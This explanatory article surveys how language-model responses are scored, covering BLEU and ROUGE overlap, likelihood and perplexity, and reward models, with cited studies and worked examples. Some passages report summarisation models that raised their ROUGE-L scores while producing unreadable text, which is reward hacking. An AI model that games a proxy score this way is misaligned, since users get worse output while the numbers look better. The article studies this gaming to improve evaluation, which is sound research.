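# Response quality beyond token-level metrics, and how reward models try to measure it

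## Responses, reference answers and ways of scoring them

The quality of a language model's response is how well the response serves the person who asked for it and anyone else it may affect. Developers measure quality to compare models and to train them to respond better. Some measures work on the words themselves, either by counting how many a response shares with an answer that a person wrote or by taking the probability that a language model gives to the response. The main alternative is to train a second neural network, called a reward model, on people's judgements of which responses are better, and to use its output as the score. All of these scores imperfectly measure what people want from an answer.

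### How a model produces a response

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's online course on training language models describes writing as repeated prediction. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program picks one (usually at random, with more likely tokens picked more often), appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the program picks a special token that marks the end of the text. The prompt is the starting sequence, including the user's question and any earlier turns of the conversation. The response is everything the model adds.

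A model first acquires this ability by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At that stage it continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that comes afterwards, gives an example in which two models continue the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B correctly names George W. Bush but then runs on through the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a plant-breeding treaty, so its continuation is not much use as an answer. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

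Because the program draws tokens at random, one prompt can lead to many different responses, some better than others. Researchers who train models by trial and error call the model a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, which turns a heater on or off depending on the room's temperature. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. Training makes good responses more probable, so someone has to define "good" in a form a computer can use.

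### Three sources of a score

People can judge responses, but not fast enough to keep up with training. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, the last stage of training used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so a program had to score each response as the model produced it (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Developers also need automatic scores for evaluation, because they want to compare many versions of a model on the same prompts. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that scoring for training and scoring for evaluation are the same task. The researchers working on each have stayed mostly separate, so they have invented different terms for the same ideas and repeated each other's mistakes.

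An example in Lambert's course shows how the scores differ. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other attributes the colour to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". Lambert marks the first as better.

An overlap score counts how many words, or sequences of words, in a response also appear in a reference answer, which is a response that the evaluators accept as good. Suppose a physics teacher supplies the reference answer "Air scatters blue light more than red light." If words must match exactly, the good response contains three of the teacher's eight words ("blue", "more" and "than") and the vague response contains two ("blue" and "light"). The good response scores only slightly higher, partly because it contains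 "than". It gets no credit for "scattered" because the teacher wrote "scatters". *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) describes ROUGE, a standard overlap score for summaries, as counting how many word sequences from the reference summaries appear in the new one.

Likelihood is the probability that a language model assigns to the whole response, and it needs no reference answer. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. Phrases that often follow such a prompt raise the likelihood, so an unusual word lowers it even when the word is apt. Likelihood also tends to fall with length, because each additional token can only shrink the product. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, because a language model computes these probabilities anyway.

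A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a rater's judgement of which is better. Early judgements came from people, but many now come from other AI models. The reward model is a neural network, usually one that began as a language model, that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers adjust it until it tends to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number (the standard calculation is based on a statistical model of comparisons from 1952). It can then score responses that nobody has judged.

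Overlap and likelihood are called token-level metrics because they are calculated by matching tokens or multiplying their probabilities, even though each gives a single number for a whole response. A reward model has no such fixed formula. Its score can depend on any feature of the text that the network has learned from the judgements, which makes it appealing but also causes many of its faults.

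### Two ways of training

The choice of score matters most in training, where developers use two broad methods. One of these, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to raise the likelihood of example responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good behaviour, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such responses. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that the model usually trains only on the tokens of the response, so that it learns to answer questions rather than imitate them.

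The training signal here arrives token by token. In the teacher's sentence, the word after "Air scatters blue light more than" is "red", and the penalty depends only on how much probability the model gives to "red". A model that favours "orange", which would also be true, gets the same penalty as one that favours "violet", which would be false, if both give "red" the same probability. Such details may average out over many thousands of examples, and supervised fine-tuning does produce models that answer questions. But it trains the model to reproduce the example, so the qualities that make the example good affect training only indirectly.

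Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, further training made their models worse at predicting held-out demonstrations. But human ratings of the models' responses kept improving, as did the reward model's scores. Stopping when likelihood on held-out demonstrations began to fall would therefore have produced responses that people rated lower.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The policy produces a complete response, something scores it, and the training program adjusts the policy to make the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. When the score comes from a reward model built on human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the InstructGPT set-up, the reward model gave each response a single number, and the trial ended there. (The program also applied a penalty at each token for drifting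 from the supervised model, to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the score.) Because the reward model scores the response as a whole, a good word in a bad response becomes less likely along with the rest. The choices that tend to go with high scores become apparent only over many responses.

According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning updates a model per token, while training on comparisons tunes it at the level of the response. Lambert adds that supervised fine-tuning shows the model a specific response to learn, whereas comparisons also show it which responses to avoid. InstructGPT added this stage after supervised fine-tuning, and raters preferred its responses to those of the supervised model about 73% of the time.

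Training recipes have since gained many more stages, and in 2026 a large share of reinforcement learning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Reward models are less needed for these problems. However, much of what people ask for has no answer to check. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering.

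### What people want from a response

For such requests, developers need to define what makes a response good. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this one of the most prominent and influential frameworks for assistants, and Ouyang and colleagues adopted a version of it.

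On this definition, a helpful assistant clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question as concisely and efficiently as possible, unless doing so would cause harm, and asks for details when it needs them. Ideally, it also redirects misguided requests. For example, someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is used to control a processor directly, probably needs to hear about other tools. No token is helpful by itself, and even a whole response may be helpful in one conversation but not in another. "Which version do you have?" is a good response to a vague request for technical support, but an irritating one when the user has just given the version number.

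At its most basic, honesty means giving accurate information. Askell and colleagues also ask for calibration, so that an assistant which claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, and for honesty about the assistant's own abilities. The same offer to book a flight can be honest or misleading, depending on whether the system can book flights. Calibration can only be checked across many responses. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they could not measure honesty directly, because they would have to compare what a model states with what it believes, and they had no way to find out what it believes. They measured truthfulness instead, and conceded that their two tests covered only a small part of it.

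Harmlessness, the third criterion, depends most on circumstances. A harmless assistant avoids being offensive or discriminatory, openly or through subtext. It declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues write that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures, and depends on the query, the user, and the time and place. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of toxic text, which does harm when a chatbot sends it to a customer but may be useful for training a toxicity detector. They first asked raters to mark potentially harmful responses, but this required too much guessing about how people would use the text, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether a response was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

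The criteria can also conflict. Helping one person build a bomb harms others, and an honest remark may hurt the person who hears it. Askell and colleagues say that all three criteria are at least somewhat subjective, and that those who deploy an assistant must take responsibility for how they define the criteria. Any single quality score implies some trade-off between the criteria, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately.

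### Checking a score against people

Lambert observes that people can easily recognize a helpful answer but struggle to define "helpful" as a formula. Reward models therefore learn from people's judgements. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for instance, raters talked with a model and chose between two whole responses at each stage of the conversation. A second model was trained on those choices, and its scores served as rewards. Still, a network trained on judgements may not reproduce them, and a cruder score might work just as well. This leaves open which of the three numbers tracks quality and how one would find out.

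The most direct check is to collect fresh human choices between pairs of responses and count how often a score rates the preferred response higher. This share is the score's ranking accuracy, and chance would give 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this check to ROUGE, likelihood and reward models on the same task. It also applied a harsher one, which is to generate many summaries, keep the one with the highest score, and ask people whether they like it. A score can do well on ordinary pairs and badly here, because picking the maximum tends to select responses that the score overrates. Reliability also depends on whether a score is used to compare systems or individual responses. According to *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, ROUGE ranks whole summarisation systems reliably when averaged over many documents, but it can hardly separate good from bad summaries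 of the same document, which reinforcement learning requires.

Human choices are themselves an inconsistent standard. The raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group agreed about 77% of the time. A score can exceed these figures. If each rater sided with the majority view 84% of the time, independently of the others, two raters would agree on about 73% of pairs, but a score that always matched the majority view would agree with any one rater on 84%. Still, with this much disagreement between raters, a ranking accuracy of 70% is a much better result than it sounds.

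Agreement among raters does not show that they are right, either. InstructGPT's raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the users wanted. Askell and colleagues found a different limit when contractors compared models of several sizes in about 6,000 head-to-head choices. The ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed the plateau to the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly.

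## Scores that count overlap with a reference answer

Overlap scores began in machine translation, where developers wanted to check each change to a system without human judges. In 2002 Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU, a formula that compares a system's translations with translations by people. Lin adapted the idea to summaries in 2004 as ROUGE. Researchers later used both scores for chatbots and question answering, where good answers to one prompt can differ far more than good translations of one sentence.

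### BLEU and ROUGE

Both scores count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. "Asking your doctor" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram, if each word is one token. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. It clips the count, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the response "doctor doctor doctor" would have perfect 1-gram precision against any reference that mentions a doctor. For each length n:

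pₙ = clipped matches of length n ÷ all n-grams of length n in the response

Precision alone favours short responses, because a single well-chosen word can score 1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the response's length c and the reference's length r:

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The usual choice is N = 4. Because the formula multiplies the precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely matters in the intended use, where evaluators add up the counts for an entire test set before dividing. If there are several reference answers, an n-gram can match any of them, which allows for different wordings. But Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) pointed out that translation researchers very often applied BLEU to single sentences with a single reference, although its designers had meant it for large documents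 and multiple references.

ROUGE puts more weight on recall, the share of the reference that the response covers. This suits summaries, where leaving out the main point is a serious fault. ROUGE-N divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If that list has L words, the reference has r and the response has c, then recall is L/r and precision is L/c. Evaluators usually report the harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, which simplifies to 2L/(r + c).

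### A worked example

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen, a painkiller, while on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. The reference answer is "No, do not take ibuprofen with warfarin without asking your doctor."

Response A gives dangerous advice: "Yes, do take ibuprofen with warfarin without asking your doctor." Response B gives good advice: "Avoid that combination, since it raises the risk of bleeding; call your pharmacist first." The scores below ignore punctuation and capital letters.

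| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-gram precision | 9/10 | 1/14 |
| 2-gram precision | 7/9 | 0/13 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.905 | 1 |
| BLEU with N = 2 | 0.76 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 9/11 = 0.82 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.86 | 0.08 |

Nine of A's ten words appear in the reference (all but "yes"), as do seven of its nine two-word sequences (all but "yes do" and "do take"). The reference has eleven words, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 11/10), or 0.905, and BLEU with N = 2 is 0.905 × √(9/10 × 7/9), or about 0.76. With the usual N = 4 it is still 0.71. B shares only the word "your" with the reference. The words "no" and "not" decide whether the advice is safe, but the formulas give them the same weight as "with" and "your".

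Adding a second reference answer, "Avoid taking them together, since it raises the risk of bleeding", would raise B's two-gram BLEU from 0 to 0.54. A's would stay at 0.76, because a new reference can add matches but cannot remove the ones A already has. Extra references therefore make the scoring fairer to good answers with unexpected wording, but they don't correct the high scores of bad answers that share wording with a reference.

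### Matching tokens by meaning

One fix is to give credit for words that mean nearly the same thing. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU rates "people like visiting places abroad" above the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". Their score compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each token, instead of requiring exact matches. They mainly used BERT, which takes the surrounding words into account, so the same word has different embeddings in different sentences.

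BERTScore compares every token in the reference with every token in the response by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. For each reference token it keeps the highest similarity, and the average of these is recall:

R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the embeddings of the reference's tokens and the y's are those of the response's tokens, all scaled to length 1. Precision instead matches each response token to its closest reference token, and the F1 score combines the two as before. Evaluators can also give rarer tokens more weight. In tests on translation and image captions, Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore matched human judgement better than existing overlap scores did.

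Response B would score higher under BERTScore, since "avoid" is close in meaning to "do not take", and "pharmacist" to "doctor". But A would probably still score high, because nine of its ten words also appear in the reference, mostly with the same neighbours. BERTScore allows for different wording, but it still measures resemblance to the reference. This example was built to expose that weakness, so it doesn't show how often overlap misleads in practice. To find that out, researchers had to compare the scores with people's ratings.

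### Early checks against human judgement

BLEU was made for machine translation. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that a translation can be reordered in many ways without lowering its BLEU score. One example is an 18-token machine translation about a prisoner being flown to Miami, which had 10 two-token matches with its four references. Cutting the sentence wherever two neighbouring tokens do not form a match leaves eight pieces. Rearranging the pieces breaks no match, so BLEU does not fall. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and nearly all of them are gibberish. For some longer sentences, the number of possible orders exceeded 10⁷³.

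No real system shuffles its sentences like this, so Callison-Burch and colleagues also looked for failures in practice. In a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, human judges ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had produced this entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. In one sentence it had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", a good translation with few matching words. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in the judges' ratings of how much meaning the seven entries conveyed, but 87% when this entry was excluded. The other six were all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU.

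A second test, which involved no human editing, gave a similar result. Systran, a system built on hand-written rules, had a slightly lower BLEU score than a statistical system trained on 1/64 of the available data. Three judges who rated translations of 300 French sentences found Systran much better than its BLEU score implied. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking changes to a single system and for comparing systems of the same type, but advised against using it to compare systems of different types.

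Conversation is harder to score, because a speaker can reply in many ways that have nothing in common. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give the example of a friend who suggests seeing a movie. In the reference reply, the speaker turns the idea down and proposes something active. "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is just as sensible but has a BLEU score of 0.

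Liu and colleagues asked 25 student volunteers to rate replies from 1 to 5, and dropped two who agreed too little with the rest. The volunteers rated 100 replies to Twitter conversations and 100 to technical-support conversations about the operating system Ubuntu. Each conversation had five candidate replies, including one by a person and one picked at random from elsewhere, so there were large differences in quality for a useful score to detect. On Twitter, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.36 for BLEU (with N = 2), where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was 0.12 for ROUGE-L and at most 0.23 for scores based on an older, simpler kind of embedding. None of the scores had a statistically significant correlation with the Ubuntu ratings. The volunteers were consistent with each other, since the ratings of two randomly chosen groups of them correlated at about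 0.95.

Even the 0.36 was partly due to superficial matches, since it fell to 0.20 after Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words such as "the". Their study covered only 20 conversations from each source and gave each one a single reference reply. These were poor conditions for testing overlap, but most chatbot researchers were using it under the same conditions at the time.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) tested how well a useless long answer could score in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. Their questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users ask for simple explanations and others reply with a paragraph or more. Repeating the question five times scored 20.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while two published question-answering systems scored 16.1 and 18.5. On a separate test set, the repeated question beat only the weaker system.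 Repeating the question scores well because it contains names and topics that good answers also mention, and because longer text tends to raise ROUGE-L.

ROUGE-L also failed at the top of the range. Krishna and colleagues' system, then the best on the public leaderboard, scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question averaged 21.2 against the other human answers. Volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties. They said both were often fluent but one eventually wandered off topic. The human answers may have scored low partly because Reddit users can read earlier replies and avoid repeating them, but that would not explain why ROUGE-L ranked the system above the human writers while the volunteers did the reverse.

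Krishna and colleagues concluded that ROUGE-L is not a meaningful measure for such answers. They tested no other automatic metric, as *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out. All of these experiments also used references written by people and responses from systems much weaker than today's. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) computed BLEU against five references written by AI models, most of them strong. BLEU then agreed with people's choices between chatbot responses 74.2% of the time, close to the rates for the reward models they also tested.

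### Ranking systems and ranking responses

Overlap scores sometimes agree closely with human judgement. On a 2018 set of translation systems, Zhang and colleagues found that BLEU correlated with human judgement at 0.97 or higher for six of the seven languages translated into English. These correlations are between scores for whole systems, averaged or pooled over a test set, while the weak correlations that Liu and colleagues found are for individual responses.

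An overlap score can be reliable for choosing between two systems but close to useless for choosing between two responses, in large part because a system's score is averaged over many prompts. Part of any response's score is luck, because a good response may not happen to use the reference's words. Suppose one system is better by an amount worth 0.02 on the score, while luck moves each response's score up or down by about 0.10. On a single prompt, the better system's response will have the higher score only about 56% of the time. Over 1,000 prompts, the luck mostly cancels out, and the better system will almost certainly have the higher average.

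Averaging only removes errors that affect both systems alike. If the better system habitually uses words that the reference writers avoid, it loses points on prompt after prompt. Suppose this lowers its score by 0.03 on average, so that it trails by 0.01. Over 1,000 prompts, the worse system will score higher about 99% of the time, and adding more prompts makes this even more likely. This may have happened to Systran, whose hand-written rules produced different wording than the statistical systems did. It may also affect scores for open-ended conversation. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), BLEU and ROUGE-L scores over a whole test set correlated negatively with human evaluation, at −0.88 for BLEU with N = 4 and −0.80 for ROUGE-L.

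BLEU also works poorly on individual responses because most good replies share no four-word sequence with a single reference. The four-gram precision is then zero, which makes the whole score zero. Evaluators add a small constant to avoid this, but then the ranking depends on tiny differences. In Liu and colleagues' dialogue data, only four replies had a four-gram BLEU score noticeably different from zero.

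ROUGE also correlates weakly with human ratings. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) compared it with human ratings of individual news summaries from three systems. ROUGE-L had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance (how well a summary captured the important parts of the article), which makes it a poor signal for reinforcement learning.

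### Training on overlap scores

Researchers trained models on overlap scores anyway, because the field judged its systems by BLEU or ROUGE rather than by likelihood. Wu and colleagues (2016) did this on a large scale in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. They first trained a model on likelihood and then refined it by reinforcement learning. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they rewarded each translation with a variant called GLEU, the smaller of n-gram precision and n-gram recall. They kept likelihood in the training objective throughout and stopped when BLEU on held-out sentences no longer rose.

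Wu and colleagues reported that refining the model in this way improved results considerably, even with large amounts of training data. But such training should raise BLEU scores whether or not readers notice an improvement. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) found that BLEU scores and human judgements can disagree. Training on BLEU raised a German-to-English system's BLEU score from 30.2 to 31.0, while training on BLEURT, a neural network's estimate of translation quality, lowered it to 28.9. Yet across the three language pairs that people judged, the BLEURT-trained systems left out less of the original meaning. Judgements of the translations' overall adequacy were more mixed.

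Overlap can be a sound target when a task has few good answers. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used a different n-gram score, also called GLEU, to train a model to correct sentences. This score takes the uncorrected sentence into account as well as the references, and it agreed closely with human rankings of several correction systems. A corrected sentence usually keeps most of the original words, and the test set had four references for each sentence, so a good correction was likely to match one of them.

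The results were worse for summaries, where good answers can vary much more. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three models to summarise news articles: one using only ROUGE-L as its reward, one using only likelihood, and one using both. Five people rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had written them. The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. The model trained on both had the most readable and most relevant summaries, and it still had higher ROUGE scores than the likelihood-only model.

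Scialom and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different summarisation model and found a steeper drop. Training with a ROUGE-L reward raised ROUGE-L from 37.4 to 41.6, well above earlier published systems. Readability, as rated by three English speakers on 50 articles, fell from 7.07 to 2.14 out of 10, while relevance fell only from 5.82 to 5.48. The summaries tended to begin sensibly and then degenerate into meaningless text. This run still included some likelihood training, which therefore does not guarantee readable text.

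This may have happened because ROUGE-L allows any number of words between matches, so a summary can gain by adding words that the reference probably contains, even if they do not form a sentence. The other scores fit this explanation. The trained model's ROUGE-1 score, which counts matching single words, rose from 42.2 to 45.6, while its ROUGE-2 score, which counts matching two-word sequences, fell from 17.8 to 16.3.

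Scialom and colleagues also tried a reward that combined ROUGE-L with a test of whether a question-answering program could find facts from the article in the summary. They weighted the two parts to fit earlier human ratings. ROUGE-L rose only slightly, to 37.9, but relevance rose to 6.21 and readability stayed almost unchanged at 6.96. This model gave readers better summaries than the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, even though its ROUGE-L score was almost four points lower.

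## Likelihood as a measure of quality

Likelihood does not require a reference answer, but it measures how well a model predicts a text, and a predictable text may not be good.

### The cross-entropy loss

Write y₁ to y_T for the tokens of a response to a prompt x. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it, so the likelihood of the whole response is:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

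Such products quickly become tiny, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The cross-entropy loss is this sum with its sign reversed:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 and a token with a probability of 1/100 adds 4.6. Perplexity is e^(L/T), where L/T is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the average loss is the same as if the model had chosen each token from 12 equally likely ones.

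Training lowers the average loss over many examples. Suppose that 70% of the example texts continue "Air scatters blue light more than" with "red", and 30% continue it with "violet". If the model gives "red" a probability of q and "violet" the rest, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is lowest when q is exactly 0.7. The same holds for whole texts. If D is the distribution of the examples, the average loss has two parts:

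average loss = H(D) + KL(D ‖ p)

The first part, the entropy of D, measures how varied the examples are and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the examples, and is zero only when they match. Minimising the loss therefore trains the model to write what the example writers wrote, as often as they wrote it. "Violet" is false here, since air scatters violet light even more than blue, but a model that gave "violet" no probability would have an infinite loss.

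### What the loss leaves out

The violet example shows one way likelihood and quality can differ. As *Learning to summarize from human feedback* points out, the loss pushes a model to give some probability to every example, including poor ones. Developers can remove bad examples before training, but then the judgement of quality comes from the developers rather than the loss.

The loss also treats serious and trivial errors alike. Suppose the example text is "The Battle of Hastings occurred in 1066", and each word or number is one token. A model that splits its probability equally between "occurred" and "happened" has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and so does a model that splits its probability equally between "1066" and "1067". The first model's uncertainty is harmless, but the second model will give the wrong date half the time. A well-trained model usually assigns the true date a higher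 probability because "1066" follows such words far more often than "1067" across many texts, not because the loss gives the date more weight than the verb.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, made this explicit by rewriting the cross-entropy loss as a form of reinforcement learning in which each trial lasts for one token. The model draws a token a to follow the example text so far, and its reward is:

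r(a) = 1/p(a) if a is the example's next token, and 0 otherwise

Dividing by p(a) makes up for how rarely the model samples an improbable token. All other tokens get a reward of zero, and they become less probable only because the probabilities must add up to 1.

During training, the model only continues the example writer's text. When it later writes a response, each token follows tokens the model generated, so an early mistake can lead it into situations that its training never covered. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists this mismatch as a third cause of the gap between likelihood and quality. Reinforcement learning on complete responses avoids the mismatch because the score applies to text the model produced.

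### Loss on held-out examples

Evaluators can measure the likelihood a model assigns to its own response or to a reference answer. The likelihood of its own response shows how predictable that response is to the model. The likelihood of a reference answer shows how well the model predicts a good response that someone else wrote, so it describes the model and does not score any particular response. Developers have long used this second measure to decide when to stop training. They track the loss on held-out examples and stop when it starts to rise.

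Stopping then would have been too early for InstructGPT, because human ratings were still improving. OpenAI instead trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations and chose the final supervised model by its reward model score.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in a 65-billion-parameter model trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. As training went on, the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange got worse while its responses got better. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters showed similar trends. Zhou and colleagues therefore ignored perplexity and picked a version of the model by hand, using 50 held-out prompts. The evidence on quality is weaker than InstructGPT's because ChatGPT graded the responses instead of people. The top grade of six also called for headings, bullet points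 or numbered lists, so some of the improvement may have been in formatting.

A later experiment produced a much larger gap and used human raters. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several models on the same 2,000 short passages 20 times over, until they could predict them almost perfectly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised perplexity on the openings of other texts from 36 to 389. The model then continued those texts, always choosing the most probable token. Raters found its longer continuations at least as good as the original author's 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6% before the extra training. Part of this gain arose because the original model does badly when it always chooses the most probable token. The original model reached 38.5% when it drew tokens with some randomness, as is usual.

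Perplexity rose so much because the extra training made the model very confident. Its most likely token had an average probability of 74%, compared with 48% before. If such a model gives "began" a probability of 99.99% and the author wrote "started", that one token adds at least 9.2 to the loss, even though "began" would have been just as good. Something similar may have happened with InstructGPT and LIMA, since repeated passes over a small set of examples tend to make a model more confident.

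This evidence counts against held-out loss as a measure of response quality, but not against likelihood as a training objective. LIMA was trained without a reward model or reinforcement learning, yet crowd workers judged its responses at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The two had different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the training method, but it suggests that likelihood training can produce good responses when people choose the examples well.

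### The most probable text

If likelihood measured quality, the most probable response would be the best one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by having GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They compared several ways of choosing tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts and extends each one. Pure sampling draws at random from all tokens according to their probabilities. Nucleus sampling, which they proposed, draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%.

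| Text | Perplexity under the model | Share ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The two methods that favor high likelihood produced very probable text, but much of it was useless. A perplexity of 1.48 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 68%, compared with 8% for human-written text. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, beam search named the university behind the discovery and then repeated the name over and over. Holtzman and colleagues found that nearly any phrase becomes more probable each time it appears, so loops reinforce themselves. Pure sampling, by contrast, occasionally draws very improbable tokens, and the text drifts into nonsense.

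Even a perfect model of human writing would have this problem to some degree, so errors in GPT-2's probabilities cannot fully explain it. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet a real sequence almost always contains around 30 tails. Similarly, the most probable text takes the predictable option nearly everywhere, and people do not write like that. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human language is less predictable by nature, because speakers avoid stating the obvious. They expected that larger models with the same training objective would not solve the problem.

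Later work attributes more of the problem to training. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that models repeat themselves more when their training data contains more repetition. Keeping a model from attending to repeated words during training greatly reduced the problem. Newer models still repeat themselves, including reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), these models can keep returning to the same one or two lines of reasoning when they always choose the most probable token. The study traces these loops to errors in what the models have learned. Choosing tokens more randomly helps the models escape the loops but doesn't correct the errors.

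Likelihood is still informative over most of its range. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowd workers to rate 100 short continuations by a GPT-2 model, chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they called the likelihood trap. In one example, where the prompt is about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 is gibberish, one at −86 is a reasonable sentence, and one at −23 mostly repeats the prompt. The turning point would differ for other models and text lengths.

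Fewer than 0.5% of the model's random samples were more probable than the turning point. Likelihood is therefore fairly useful for filtering nonsense out of ordinary samples, but it fails when a program searches for the most probable text. Zhang and colleagues tried to exploit this by favouring probable texts while discarding everything above the turning point, but this produced worse results than ordinary methods such as nucleus sampling.

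The trap also matters less when the prompt largely determines the output. Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is a smaller problem in translation and summarisation for this reason. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, always taking the most probable token gave better summaries than random sampling. Those summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so repetitive loops had little room to develop.

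### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the reference answer

Likelihood has recently returned as a reward for reasoning models. On problems with checkable answers, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Essays have no such check, but there may be a reference answer. The model reads the prompt x and writes its reasoning z, and the training program then places the reference answer a* after the reasoning and measures how probable the model finds it:

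r = log p(a* | x, z)

Reasoning that leads towards the reference answer earns a higher reward. (Rewards based on the ratio of two models' likelihoods work differently, since they score the response itself.)

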